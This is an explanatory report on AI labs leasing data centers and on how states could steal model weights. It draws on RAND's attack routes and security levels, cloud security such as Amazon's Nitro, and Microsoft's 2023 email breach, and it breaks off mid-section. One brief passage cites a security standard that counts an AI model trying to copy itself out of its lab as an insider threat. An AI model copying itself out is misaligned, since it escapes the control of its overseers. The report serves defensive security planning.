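# Does Owning Data Centers Make AI Labs More Secure and More Independent of Cloud Providers?

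## What does it mean for an AI lab to own a data center?

A data center is a building full of computers, together with the power supply and cooling that keep them running. AI labs, the companies that train the largest AI models, need a lot of data center space, and the independent labs have mostly rented it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, grew large using computers owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These three are the main hyperscalers, very large cloud companies that rent out computing from their own data centers. Since 2025, both labs have also been arranging sites of their own. The contracts for these sites are mostly leases, although headlines tend to describe the labs as building or owning data centers. The parts of a site that a lab controls differ a lot from one lease to the next.

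### What the machines hold

A trained AI model consists of numbers called weights. To find them, a lab starts from random numbers, has the model predict text, measures the error, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it, and repeats this for weeks or months on tens of thousands of chips. The result is a file. Anyone who copies the file and has enough chips can run the model without paying to train it. The file is also small. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a consumer hard drive.

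A lab cannot keep a model's weights locked away in one place and run the model somewhere else. To produce each word of an answer, a chip reads weights from its own memory and multiplies them by the numbers that represent the user's text. If each chip has 200 gigabytes of memory, a two-terabyte model needs at least ten chips for a single working copy, and a lab that serves millions of people runs many copies, in every place where it has found capacity. Training also spreads the weights, because the chips constantly exchange updates and the system periodically saves the full set to storage so that a crash does not destroy months of work. Encryption protects the weights on a disk or a cable, but an ordinary chip needs them unencrypted to calculate with them.

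Anyone who administers, repairs or breaks into the machines could get access to the model weights, so it matters who runs the data center. But a lab's new data center protects only the copies inside it, and Anthropic still gets computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, as Forlini reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026).

The industry measures data centers by the electricity they can draw. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Each gigawatt of AI capacity takes an investment of $50 billion or more, including chips, according to *AI*, a newsletter post on Anthropic's expansion (Parekh, 2026).

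### Six layers of control

"Ownership" of a data center bundles together at least six things, and a different company can hold each of them.

Whoever holds the land and the building decides where the fences go and who else may rent space inside. The same company often supplies the power, through a grid connection or on-site generators, but it doesn't have to. Anthropic rents its buildings, yet in November 2026 it took over orders for 1.7 gigawatts of gas generators for $3.4 billion, according to a Financial Times report summarized in *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports* (Stan, 2026).

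Most of the money goes into the servers and chips. Data Center Frontier's *TeraWulf's $19B Anthropic Lease Puts Its Brownfield AI Strategy to the Test* reports that Anthropic has agreed to pay $19 billion over 20 years for 401 megawatts at a campus in Kentucky, or roughly $2.4 million per megawatt a year. For a campus in Louisiana with 245 megawatts of usable computing, Parekh cites an analyst's estimate of $200 million a month to lease the chips from a cloud provider, or close to $10 million per megawatt a year. The comparison is crude because the sites and the kinds of estimate differ, but it suggests that the rent for the building is about a quarter of the rent for the chips.

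Running a data center day to day takes technicians to replace failed parts, guards to check badges, and engineers to monitor the cooling. Many of these people work for contractors. Companies publish little about these operations, although the staff physically handle the machines.

The software platform is the set of programs that divide the machines among jobs and decide who may log in. A cloud provider normally supplies it. Some providers also offer bare metal, servers without the provider's software layer, and the customer must then secure that layer itself. A lab can also add its own software on top. Anthropic spent years on a system that sends each job to a suitable chip across its cloud providers, and Forlini describes this system as a way to cut costs and depend less on any one supplier.

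The last layer is the sales channel. A business can buy access to a model directly from the lab or through a cloud company where it already has an account, as Amazon's customers do when they use Claude through Bedrock. A new data center does not by itself change this layer.

The common arrangements divide these layers differently. In ordinary cloud rental, the lab uses some of a provider's servers. A provider can also dedicate an entire campus to one customer and still run it. In colocation, several companies keep their own servers in a building run by a landlord. Under a direct lease, a lab rents a whole building or campus and controls the servers in it, with no cloud provider in between.

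| Layer | Ordinary cloud rental | Campus dedicated to one customer | Colocation | Direct lease | Full ownership |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Land and building | Cloud provider | Cloud provider or its landlord | Landlord, with other tenants inside | Landlord, with the lab as sole tenant | Lab |
| Power | Cloud provider | Cloud provider | Landlord | Landlord or lab, depending on the contract | Lab, usually with a utility |
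| Servers and chips | Cloud provider | Cloud provider | Lab | Lab, which may itself lease them | Lab |
| Daily operation | Cloud provider | Cloud provider | Landlord for the building, lab for its servers | Landlord or contractor for the building, lab or contractor for the servers | Lab, often with contractors |
| Software platform | Cloud provider, except on bare metal | Cloud provider, except on bare metal | Lab | Lab | Lab |
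| Sales channel | Lab, cloud companies or both | Lab, cloud companies or both | Lab, cloud companies or both | Lab, cloud companies or both | Lab, cloud companies or both |

A dedicated campus and a direct lease look the same from the outside, since each is a large site used by one AI company. Project Rainier is a dedicated campus, where Amazon provides the machines and Anthropic uses them. Amazon had switched on nearly half a million of its own Trainium2 chips for Anthropic by late 2025, as Fierce Network reported in *What does Anthropic's $50B data center project mean for hyperscalers?* Under a direct lease, Anthropic would instead choose the chips, install its own software and decide who gets an account on the servers.

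### Whose sites are they?

Anthropic began its move in November 2025, when it announced a $50 billion investment in custom data centers in Texas and New York, with sites coming online through 2026 (Anthropic, 2025). Its partner was Fluidstack, a neocloud (a newer, smaller company that builds or rents out data centers mainly for AI). *Anthropic Commits $50 Billion to Build AI Data Centers in US* (Bloomberg, 2025) described the project as the first major build-out that Anthropic had taken on directly rather than through cloud partners. By Parekh's rule of thumb, $50 billion pays for about one gigawatt of the roughly 15 that Anthropic has so far committed to rent or lease from all its suppliers.

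The "direct" arrangement still involved several other companies. According to Lockwood's online notes on Fluidstack, a developer such as Hut 8, TeraWulf or Cipher Mining prepares the land and constructs the building, Fluidstack leases land and power from the developer, and Anthropic runs its workloads there. Lockwood also lists Fluidstack as installing and operating the chips, networks and storage, but puts a question mark after this. The uncertainty matters because whichever company does this work would have its employees handling the servers.

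The split is slightly different at the Louisiana campus. Hut 8 is developing it and Fluidstack will lease and operate it, Parekh writes, while Anthropic supplies the chips, which are Google-designed TPUs. Computing there should start in the second quarter of 2027. Outsiders cannot always tell which lab uses which building. In New York, for example, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centers, lists a TeraWulf building leased to Fluidstack that likely contains TPUs and that Anthropic likely uses or will use. Epoch AI does not expect the building to reach full capacity until about the end of March 2027.

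In 2026 Anthropic began making its own deals with data center landlords. The Information's *Anthropic in Talks to Cement Control Over More Data Centers* reports that the lab was in early talks to lease up to one gigawatt directly from a developer mostly owned by the investment firm Apollo, as part of an effort to rely less on cloud providers. Parekh, who names the developer as Stream Data Centers, still described these as talks in mid-October. Other deals moved faster. By June Anthropic had more than a dozen preliminary agreements for American sites totaling over a gigawatt, and planned to manage the sites itself, according to The Star's *Anthropic pursues data center leases, seeks financial backing from Google* (2026), a Reuters item that relays The Information's reporting. In July it signed a 20-year lease with TeraWulf in Hawesville, Kentucky. On the same day TeraWulf said it would sell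 its half of a 168-megawatt site in Abernathy, Texas, to Fluidstack, and SiliconANGLE (2026) thought Anthropic might use that site too, though nobody had confirmed it.

In August, the Australian investment group Macquarie (2026) announced Theseus Infrastructure, a platform that will develop and operate data centers and lease them to Anthropic. GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves, will own the platform jointly with funds that Macquarie manages. The Next Web's *Anthropic is getting a fleet of data centres* (2026) noted that Anthropic will only rent the sites, not own, build or fund them. The partners had not named any locations, sizes or dates.

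Anthropic calls this approach "Anthropic Direct" in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26 for its stock market listing. According to Forlini, partners secure the real estate and power and continue to manage the data centers, while Anthropic leases the computing. Forlini describes this as "essentially standing up its own data centers", which shows how loosely the word "own" can be used. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), a closer reading of the same prospectus, adds that Anthropic leases the chips directly and hosts them in dedicated facilities that others operate on its behalf. The prospectus lists Fluidstack as a provider of development and operations services. The first such facility went into operation in 2026. Anthropic commits to buildings early and to chips later, so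 at some sites it holds the building years before it has chosen the chips to put in it.

Anthropic's accounts show that it is leasing data centers rather than buying them. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and had signed about $321 billion of leases that had not yet begun. A lab paying for $50 billion of construction itself would have spent far more on property and equipment. Global Data Center Hub concludes that landlords, developers, cloud providers and chip-leasing companies pay for the building shell, the substation and the hardware.

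OpenAI also rents data centers. In August 2026, it agreed to lease a site in Ohio on the grounds of a Cold War uranium enrichment plant. The site could grow to eight gigawatts and become the largest single data center for AI, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI to lease massive new AI data center in US* (2026).

Companies that run their own sites offer a contrast, but a less clear one than their reputation suggests. Google comes closest to holding all six layers, since it designs its own chips, operates its own campuses and sells its models through its own cloud. Meta builds and runs data centers on a similar scale, but it has also moved $279 billion of data center leases off its balance sheet, according to The Next Web. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, runs the Colossus sites. It leased Colossus 1 to Anthropic, and Musk said in a post quoted by Willison that the company had already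 moved its training to Colossus 2.

| Case | Closest arrangement | Latest status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic and Amazon, Project Rainier | Campus dedicated to one customer | Running since 2025 |
| Anthropic and Fluidstack, $50 billion plan | Between a dedicated campus and a direct lease | First dedicated facility open in 2026; further sites due in 2027 |
| Anthropic and TeraWulf, Kentucky | Direct lease | Signed in July 2026 |
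| Anthropic and Stream Data Centers | Direct lease | In talks in October 2026 |
| Anthropic and Theseus | Direct lease, with the landlord operating the site | Announced in August 2026, no sites named |
| OpenAI, Ohio | Lease; division of the other layers not public | Announced in August 2026 |
| xAI | Runs its own sites | Trains at Colossus 2, rents out Colossus 1 |
| Google | Full ownership, or close to it | Also rents capacity to rival labs |
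| Meta | Runs its own sites, many of them leased | Leasing on a very large scale |

Legal title is a poor test of whether a data center is a lab's own, and almost nothing in the top half of this table would pass it. A fund that invests Singapore's reserves will own part of the Theseus buildings. At a Texas campus where Anthropic holds four leases, Google is to receive about a fifth of the project in return for guaranteeing the rent, as Quartz (2026) reported. We can't tell from either stake whether the investor's staff can enter the server hall or log in to anything. That depends on who controls the machines, who operates them and whose software they run. Conversely, a lab could own a building while a contractor holds all the keys.

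### Two questions, and why their answers can differ

The labs' motives seem to be mainly commercial. Jack Gold, an analyst who spoke to Fierce Network about the Fluidstack plan, ranked control over costs, computing availability and customization ahead of keeping model development confidential. In its announcement, Anthropic said the custom design was meant to improve efficiency and did not mention protecting the weights. A site built for cheap and plentiful computing may still turn out to be safer, but that can't be assumed.

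Does controlling the building make it easier or harder to protect the model weights from a state attacker (an intelligence service, or a group backed by one, that targets a particular lab)? And is a lab with its own site independent of its partners when it still needs chipmakers, builders, landlords, lenders and rented cloud capacity?

Security and independence need separate answers because the layers of control matter differently for each. A technician who can open a server rack matters a great deal for security, whoever employs them, but the technician's employer has little leverage over the lab, which can hire another firm. A lender that has financed a campus has a strong claim on the lab's money for many years but ordinarily cannot enter the building. The sales channel affects both security and independence. A cloud company that brings in customers has leverage over the lab, and if it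 serves the model from its own machines, those machines must hold a copy of the weights.

Security and independence sometimes conflict directly. A lab that wants to be able to leave any one cloud provider will spread its work over several, and each added provider means another set of data centers where the model weights must be protected.

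## How could a state steal model weights, and which routes depend on who runs the building?

Whether a lab's weights are safer in its own data center depends on how somebody would try to steal them. Most of the vocabulary for this comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024). RAND, an American policy research organization, interviewed 32 experts for the report, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and six government specialists in information security. The report lists 38 routes, or "attack vectors", to a lab's weights. RAND included a route if it found a real attack that used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that had never become public.

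RAND sorted the ways to steal model weights into nine categories: flaws in software, stolen credentials, attacks on the access control system, ways around that system, routes specific to AI, access to isolated networks and leaked signals, physical access, supply chain attacks, and human intelligence (recruiting, bribing or blackmailing people).

A theft usually combines several routes. The attacker has to reach a machine that holds the weights, get them in readable form, and move them out without anyone stopping the transfer. For example, an attacker might enter the lab's network through a software flaw, then use a stolen password to get into the storage system. A route can be useful even if it can't carry the weights themselves. Many experts doubted that anyone could read terabytes of weights from the faint signals that electronic equipment gives off, but those signals might reveal an encryption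 key, which is tiny and would let a thief decrypt a stolen file.

The size of a weight file gives the defender only limited help. RAND assumed it would help because a large transfer is easier to notice, but a thief could shrink a trillion-weight model from two terabytes to half a terabyte by rounding each weight to four bits, and models still work fairly well after that. Transferring half a terabyte over a connection of one gigabit per second takes a little more than an hour.

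### Attackers and security levels

RAND also divided attackers into five classes by the effort behind a single operation, and matched each class with a security level that should withstand it.

| Security level | Attackers it should withstand | Upper end of the effort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited skills, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
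| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with less money but good access |
| SL4 | Standard operations of leading intelligence agencies | 100 people, one year, $10 million, with state resources |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion, with state infrastructure built over decades |

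The bottom two rows can describe the same country. RAND estimated that the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 operations a year of the kind that SL4 should stop, while only a handful of targets face the kind in the last row. A lab's exposure therefore depends on how badly a state wants its model.

RAND listed protective measures for each level, and the choice of host starts to matter at SL3. At SL1 and SL2, an ordinary cloud data center is good enough, and RAND thought smaller organizations would be better off relying on large, trusted platforms than building their own. At SL3, a lab can still use a cloud provider, but on a network reserved for sensitive data and on machines it does not share with other organizations. The lab or a high-end security firm, not the building's owner, should guard the premises, and no third-party service should have access to the weights. SL4 may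 require changes to the way data centers are set up, because at that level RAND no longer trusted software alone for the most critical protections. RAND called SL5 "currently not possible".

None of this requires a lab to own or lease a building, but it does rule out the cheapest kind of cloud rental for any lab that wants to reach SL3. Security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below that level, according to a Financial Times report summarized in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026).

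The upper security levels are less well supported than the lower ones, because RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the levels above them. Some thought the SL3 measures would already hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The experts also gave similar answers about digital attacks but very different ones about physical access, suppliers and human intelligence, which are the kinds of attack where the operator of the building matters most.

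Past thefts can't settle the disagreement, because there were no confirmed, publicly documented cases of model weight theft as of December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). RAND pointed to leaks of leading models from Meta and the French lab Mistral, but a leak is a poor guide to what an intelligence service could do. The lack of known thefts is weak evidence of safety, because many of RAND's national security experts said the vast majority of the top state operations they knew about had never become public.

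### The strongest attacker

Later work has concentrated on SL5, the top of the scale. Sella Nevo, the lead author of the RAND report, proposed a national program to reach it, with separate strands for hardware, software, personnel, facilities and shared services such as test attacks by government hackers. Although facilities are one strand of five, Nevo argued in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility could both make full use of the most advanced AI and defend it against the most capable states.

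The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, has gone into more detail. Its technical group of about 100 people includes engineers from the leading labs, government security specialists and staff from colocation companies. Security leaders from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to its work, as did the security chief of Fluidstack, which develops and operates sites for Anthropic. The resulting draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), adopts RAND's description of the strongest attacker. It assumes an effort comparable to 1,000 experts working for years, with skills years ahead of anything public, a budget of up to $1 billion and the support of state infrastructure.

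A billion dollars is about 2 percent of the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data center, which makes it a plausible sum for a state that wants what the data center produces. RAND reported market prices between $10,000 and $2.5 million for a "zero-day", a software flaw that its maker does not yet know about. At the highest price, a billion dollars would buy 400 of them. States also find zero-days themselves and reuse them, so their real costs are lower. An attacker with 50 zero-days can get through several layers of software defenses that would stop an attacker with two.

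Thiergart and colleagues expect SL5 to matter most for a lab that is close to automating AI research. At that point, a model is worth more for the research it does inside the lab than for sales to customers, and a rival state would have reason to copy or sabotage it. The draft therefore also covers research code, training data and model outputs, and it treats an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the lab as a kind of insider. A thief could also do more with the model than a paying customer could. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that whoever steals the weights could remove the safeguards and distribute the unrestricted model.

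The Stuxnet operation against Iran's nuclear program gives a sense of how far states will go. According to press reports cited by RAND, the attackers set up several front companies to get a single mechanic into the enrichment plant at Natanz, and attacked five vendors beforehand. Stuxnet was sabotage rather than theft, but it is relevant to data centers because the attackers came in through suppliers, even though the Iranian state ran the plant itself and had strong reasons to guard it.

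### Which routes change with the operator?

For a lab moving from ordinary cloud rental to a site where it controls the servers, eight of RAND's 38 routes depend mainly on the site: six of the seven kinds of physical access, eavesdropping, and the signals that equipment gives off. Two more run through providers of equipment and services and through vendors with access to data, and the move replaces one set of these companies with another. An attacker can use the other 28 against the lab's own staff, software or customers, wherever the servers are. The count is rough because the same route can involve different people. A stolen password, for instance, may belong to a lab engineer or to a cloud administrator.

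Most remote attacks belong to the group of 28. The programs that train and run models rely on a lot of outside code, and RAND warned that even widely used AI tools from reputable companies may not be secure. A lab keeps using the same tools when it moves. Its engineers also keep their accounts, and an attacker who tricks one of them into giving up a login gets that engineer's access. Configuration mistakes and forgotten copies of the weights also remain risks after the move.

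A foreign intelligence service can recruit a researcher without going near the data center. RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders are a significant danger. Recruiters can hide behind a false identity, and someone who would never help a foreign government might help a person posing as a business partner or a campaigner for openness. A state can also train people who later apply for sensitive jobs. A lab that runs its own site may have to hire more people with deep access, which would give recruiters more targets.

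Some attackers don't need the weights. In distillation, a company sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The new model is an imitation rather than a copy, but this can save years of work. In a joint advisory, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies of doing this across millions of requests since at least late 2024, through the labs' own interfaces, cloud providers and resellers. A lab that ran all its own buildings would still be exposed to distillation as long as it sold access to its models.

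Renting from a cloud provider adds two digital targets: the provider's administrator accounts and the software that controls which customers can reach which machines. RAND cites ChaosDB, a flaw in Microsoft's cloud that let outsiders take over customers' accounts remotely. If a lab leaves such a platform, flaws like that no longer threaten the machines it has moved, but the lab needs a replacement platform, which will have its own administrators and flaws. The move can make digital attacks easier or harder, depending on whether the replacement is run better than the original.

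Physical access depends more clearly on who runs the building. In a cloud data center, the provider chooses the technicians, the guards and the cleaning company. Even people whose jobs don't involve the computers can be useful to an attacker. At a bank in London, intruders posing as overnight janitors planted devices that recorded keystrokes. RAND noted that encryption alone does not stop someone who can handle the equipment, because that person may be able to wait for a legitimate user to unlock the data. According to Thiergart and colleagues, makers of commercial AI chips also exclude physical attacks from the threats their security features are meant to withstand, so security depends heavily on whether the people who can touch the chips are trustworthy.

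A lab that controls its site can decide who gets near the servers, if its contract allows it. At the sites that partners manage for Anthropic, the staff may work for Fluidstack or a landlord instead of Amazon or Google, but they still don't work for Anthropic. Security there depends a lot on how carefully their employer screens them.

Some physical dangers depend on the place more than on the operator. RAND reports that armed robbers broke into one Chicago data center four times in about two years, and better guards could presumably have prevented some of the break-ins. But during the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers forced their way into data centers across the country, and neither a cloud provider nor a lab can hold off an army.

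Sharing machines with other cloud customers creates another risk, because one customer's program can sometimes pick up traces of another's through the shared hardware. A lab can avoid this by running its own data center or by renting machines that no other customer uses from a cloud provider, as at a dedicated campus such as Amazon's Project Rainier.

Suppliers are a risk whoever runs the building. A lab with its own site may still use a cloud provider's chips, as Anthropic will when it puts Google-designed TPUs in its Louisiana campus. It also needs new suppliers to maintain the cooling, generators and locks, and these companies may be easier to break into than the lab. The American retailer Target lost the financial information of 110 million customers after attackers broke into the company that maintained its heating and air conditioning. RAND includes air conditioners in the supply chain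 that a lab has to watch at SL3. A cloud provider has teams for this work, and a lab that leaves has to do it itself or pay someone else to.

New landlords and investors can also create a route to the weights. RAND describes how an attacker can gain financial or legal leverage over an organization and use it to get access, for example by promoting a collaboration with a partner the attacker controls. Its SL4 measures include vetting investors. A lab that finances its sites through many outside companies has more investors to vet, although nothing suggests that any of Anthropic's current partners pose this danger.

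### The path of one model

The table compares two ways a lab could train a model with a trillion weights over three months and then sell access to it. In the first, the lab rents everything from cloud providers. In the second, it trains the model at a site where it controls the servers, then serves customers from that site and several rented ones, much as Anthropic does. For each step, the table lists who could get to the weights, either by doing their job or by abusing their position.

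| Step | Under both arrangements | Added by cloud rental | Added by a lab-run site |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Lab engineers; suppliers of chips and low-level software, through tampering | Cloud technicians and, except on bare metal, platform administrators | The lab's platform administrators; technicians and building staff, often from contractors |
| Storage | Lab staff with access to the files and keys | Cloud storage staff, if they can also obtain the keys | The lab's storage staff; contractors who replace and discard drives |
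| Research and testing | Researchers, and anyone who takes over their accounts | Cloud staff, as in training | Site staff, as in training |
| Transfer to other sites | Anyone who can tap the line and obtain the keys | Cloud network staff | The lab's network staff; cloud network staff at rented destinations |
| Serving customers | Lab engineers who run the service | Cloud technicians and administrators at every site | The lab's site staff, plus cloud technicians and administrators at every rented site |

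During training, the weights sit unencrypted in the memory of thousands of chips. A change of operator makes the most difference here, because it replaces the people who can log in to the underlying machines or physically open them. The lab's own engineers can reach the weights whoever runs the building.

Saving the weights during training creates more copies to steal. If the system saves the full set once a day for 90 days and nobody deletes the old versions, the lab ends up with 90 files, and the last few are almost as valuable as the finished model. Encryption protects the files as long as the keys are safe. If the lab rents from a cloud provider, it matters a great deal which of them holds the keys, but the lab can decide that without moving to its own data center.

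Researchers want copies of the weights for experiments. In *Security*, a talk on data centers and model weights, Thiergart (2025) said that labs still sometimes kept weights on researchers' laptops, though she expected the practice to fade. RAND ruled out keeping weights on laptops from SL2 upward, and at SL3 it wanted several people, including a senior executive, to approve every new full copy. A lab can adopt both rules in a rented data center, and if it ignores them, owning the building won't protect weights on a laptop that a researcher takes home.

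Sending the weights to other sites exposes them to anyone who can tap the line. Encryption should make a tap useless, but the lab again has to protect the keys. It also has to trust the machines that receive the weights.

Once the lab starts to serve customers, much of the advantage of running its own site disappears. Suppose it uses five sites and runs one of them. Cloud staff at the other four work on machines that hold complete copies of the weights, and a thief needs only one copy. The lab-run site has still protected the model during the three months of training, which may be valuable if the model is far ahead of its rivals. The site would protect a model for much longer if the lab used that model only for internal research and never sent it anywhere else. Thiergart and colleagues worry most about this situation.

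A change of operator directly affects about a quarter of RAND's routes, but it doesn't necessarily remove a quarter of the risk. RAND stressed that strong protection against one family of attacks does not make up for a gap in another, since an attacker will look for the gap. If a lab's staff accounts are easy to steal, moving the servers will hardly slow a state down. Control over the site, its staff and its suppliers becomes much more important once a lab has made remote attacks very difficult, because they may then be the easiest way left to get at the weights.

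### Secrets outside the weights

A state could also steal the knowledge of how to train a better model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's framework to these secrets, which include new model designs, training methods and ways to run models more cheaply. Such secrets have been very valuable, since better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

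Stolen weights give the thief a working model immediately, while a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Using the method requires chips, data and capable engineers, but a rival state may have all of these.

A lab can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but its training methods are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, and some fit into a few sentences. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts and identified 44 routes for stealing them, six of them new, mostly because people can pass on an idea by talking about it. The experts worried most about intelligence gathered from people, including employees who say too much at a conference or party. Thiergart gave the example of a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents about chip design.

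A secure data center can protect the code that stays inside it, but the researchers mostly work elsewhere, and experts disagreed about how much physical protection their workplaces need. Those from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that measures such as soundproof rooms were worth the cost, while most of those from the intelligence world considered them essential against states. At the highest security level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would ban remote work on the most sensitive methods, restrict travel and provide living quarters on site. Thiergart thought it would be extremely hard to get the best engineers to move to a data center in the desert because "none of them want to do that."

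## How well do large cloud providers keep outside attackers from a lab's weights?

Amazon, Google and Microsoft have been defending themselves against intelligence services since before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In 2009, hackers from China broke into Google and more than two dozen other companies in a campaign called Operation Aurora. Google then rebuilt the system that checks who is logging in to its services, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government investigation.

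A young lab can benefit from some of a cloud provider's security experience by renting its servers. In 2023, Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* noted that AI research already benefited from strict software security standards because cloud providers hosted the models. The post also recommended "two-party control", under which no engineer has permanent access to critical systems and a coworker must approve each request for time-limited access. Large technology companies already used this method widely, while Anthropic was still putting it in place.

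Large providers can also spread the cost of security over many customers. If a security chip costs $500 million to design, it adds $100 to the cost of each server for a company that installs five million of them, and $10,000 for a lab that installs 50,000. Routine maintenance benefits from scale too. Microsoft's automated systems patch about 3 million flaws a month in containers, the packages in which many cloud programs run, according to the company's *Securing our future* (2026).

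There is less public evidence about staff. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, strictly controls entry at both the perimeter and the building door, according to its *Nitro System security in context*. But providers publish little that would help an outsider judge how well they vet their technicians, so the public case for their security depends mostly on their technology.

### Amazon's security chips

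A cloud provider has to let strangers run programs on its servers without letting them take over the servers. It usually relies on a hypervisor, a program that divides one physical server into several virtual machines, which different customers can rent. On a conventional server, the hypervisor runs on the same processors as the customers' programs and handles their networking and storage. A customer who finds a flaw in the hypervisor may be able to reach other customers' data on that server.

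AWS moved most of this work onto separate hardware called Nitro. According to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, customers' programs run on the server's main board, while networking and storage run on Nitro Cards, small computers usually inside the same case. The cards encrypt data on its way to disks and other servers. They keep the keys in their own memory, where neither customers' programs nor AWS staff can read them.

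One of the cards, the Nitro Controller, checks the server each time it starts. If the startup software has changed, the data needed to continue stays encrypted and AWS immediately takes the server out of service. The controller is also the only connection between the server and AWS's management systems. Every command must include cryptographic proof of who sent it, and AWS has proved mathematically that the code reading these commands has no memory errors, a common source of serious flaws.

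A separate chip on the main board stops customers from changing the firmware, the basic software that starts the hardware. This matters most on bare-metal servers, where no hypervisor sits between the customer and the hardware. Without such protection, an attacker could rent a server, hide malicious firmware in it, return it and wait for a lab to rent the same machine.

Where AWS does use a hypervisor, the hypervisor has no networking software, general file system or way to log in. An attacker who broke into it would find few tools there and no direct route to the network. AWS can also fix flaws by replacing the hypervisor while customers' programs keep running. According to AWS, even its most privileged operators cannot read customers' data on these servers, which would also limit what an outsider could do with an operator's stolen account.

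A lab would struggle to develop anything comparable to Nitro for its first few sites. Still, most of the public information about Nitro comes from Amazon. AWS (2026) says a 2023 review by the security firm NCC Group affirmed all of Nitro's security claims. But the firm reviewed the architecture, and a well-designed system can still contain programming mistakes. Nitro also can't stop a thief who logs in with a lab engineer's account.

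### The 2023 email theft

The argument for hyperscalers depends on them using their resources well, which Microsoft did not do in 2023. That May, a Chinese espionage group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 began reading email in Microsoft's cloud with login tokens it had forged.

When a user logs in to an online service, the provider's identity system issues a temporary token, a small piece of data signed with a secret key. The email service then checks the signature instead of asking for the password again. Anyone who has the key can make tokens for other people's accounts. Storm-0558 had a key that Microsoft created in 2016.

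That key still worked, although Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021. The company replaced its consumer keys by hand, and in 2021 it stopped replacing them altogether after the manual process led to a major outage. It had no automatic alert for keys that were too old. The key was intended only for consumer accounts, but a separate programming error made Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service for businesses and governments, accept passes signed with it. Together, the key and the error gave the group access to essentially any Exchange Online account in the world.

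The group read the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 people. Its victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns, and Congressman Don Bacon. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, shortly before the Secretary of State traveled to Beijing.

Microsoft did not notice the intrusion. The State Department found it through an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that its security team had written to detect unusual access to mailboxes. The alert used logs that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive license, which few if any of the other victims had bought.

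Microsoft then investigated 46 theories of how the group had obtained the key. In a September 2023 post, it gave the theory it considered most probable, that the key had leaked in a snapshot of a crashed program's memory. It soon realized it hadn't found a snapshot containing the key, but it didn't correct the post until March 2024. When the board finished its review that month, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the group had stolen the key. It did know that the same group had been inside its corporate network in 2021, using the account of an engineer from a company Microsoft had recently bought, and had looked for documents about managing Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform.

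The board concluded that the intrusion "should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate" and needed an overhaul. It found that Microsoft had repeatedly given too little priority to security investment and risk management, and suggested that the company's leaders consider pausing new features until security had improved substantially. It was also troubled by a later break-in, disclosed in January 2024, in which Russian state hackers reached Microsoft's source code and internal systems. *Whistleblower Says Microsoft Dismissed Warnings About a Security Flaw* (Dudley and Burke, 2024) reports a former employee's account that he warned the company in 2017 about a weakness that Russian hackers later used against the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons.

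The stolen key opened email accounts, and there is no evidence that it could have opened the servers on which a lab trains its models. But the board noted that it could have opened other Microsoft applications. Cloud customers also rely on identity systems to control who can read stored files or start a server, and a similar failure there could expose a lab's weights even if the chips and physical security worked as intended.

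The review is also the best public comparison of the providers, and Microsoft looks worst in it. Where possible, Google kept a database of the passes it issued, so it could recognize a forgery. AWS used separate keys for each customer's users and made each signature valid for only one specific action. Oracle gave each customer its own pair of keys. However, the comparison covers only login systems as they stood in 2023 and early 2024, so a lab can't use it to judge which provider has the best guards or the best protection for AI chips. The board also learned about these controls from the companies that run them.

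### What has changed since 2023

Microsoft has fixed the specific weakness. According to its *Securing our future* (2025), the company announced in September 2024 that it had moved its signing keys into hardware security modules, which use a key without releasing it, and was replacing the keys automatically. Microsoft also reported that by November 2025 it had moved about 95 percent of the machines that sign passes for business accounts to confidential computing. A thief would now find it much harder to steal a key and use it for years.

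Microsoft's wider cleanup is still under way. According to its *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), three of the program's 18 objectives had reached their target and another three were close. Microsoft also reported that, by July 2026, phishing-resistant login methods protected 99.97 percent of its user-device pairs, and that it had removed public access from more than 732,000 resources and shut down 1.4 million unused applications. These figures show real work, but also how many exposed resources and unused applications a hyperscaler can accumulate. Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*, credited the company with "significant effort" after serving on the board, but most of the evidence for later progress comes from Microsoft.

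States have kept attacking data in the cloud, but the recent cases that have become public mostly began with customers or their suppliers:

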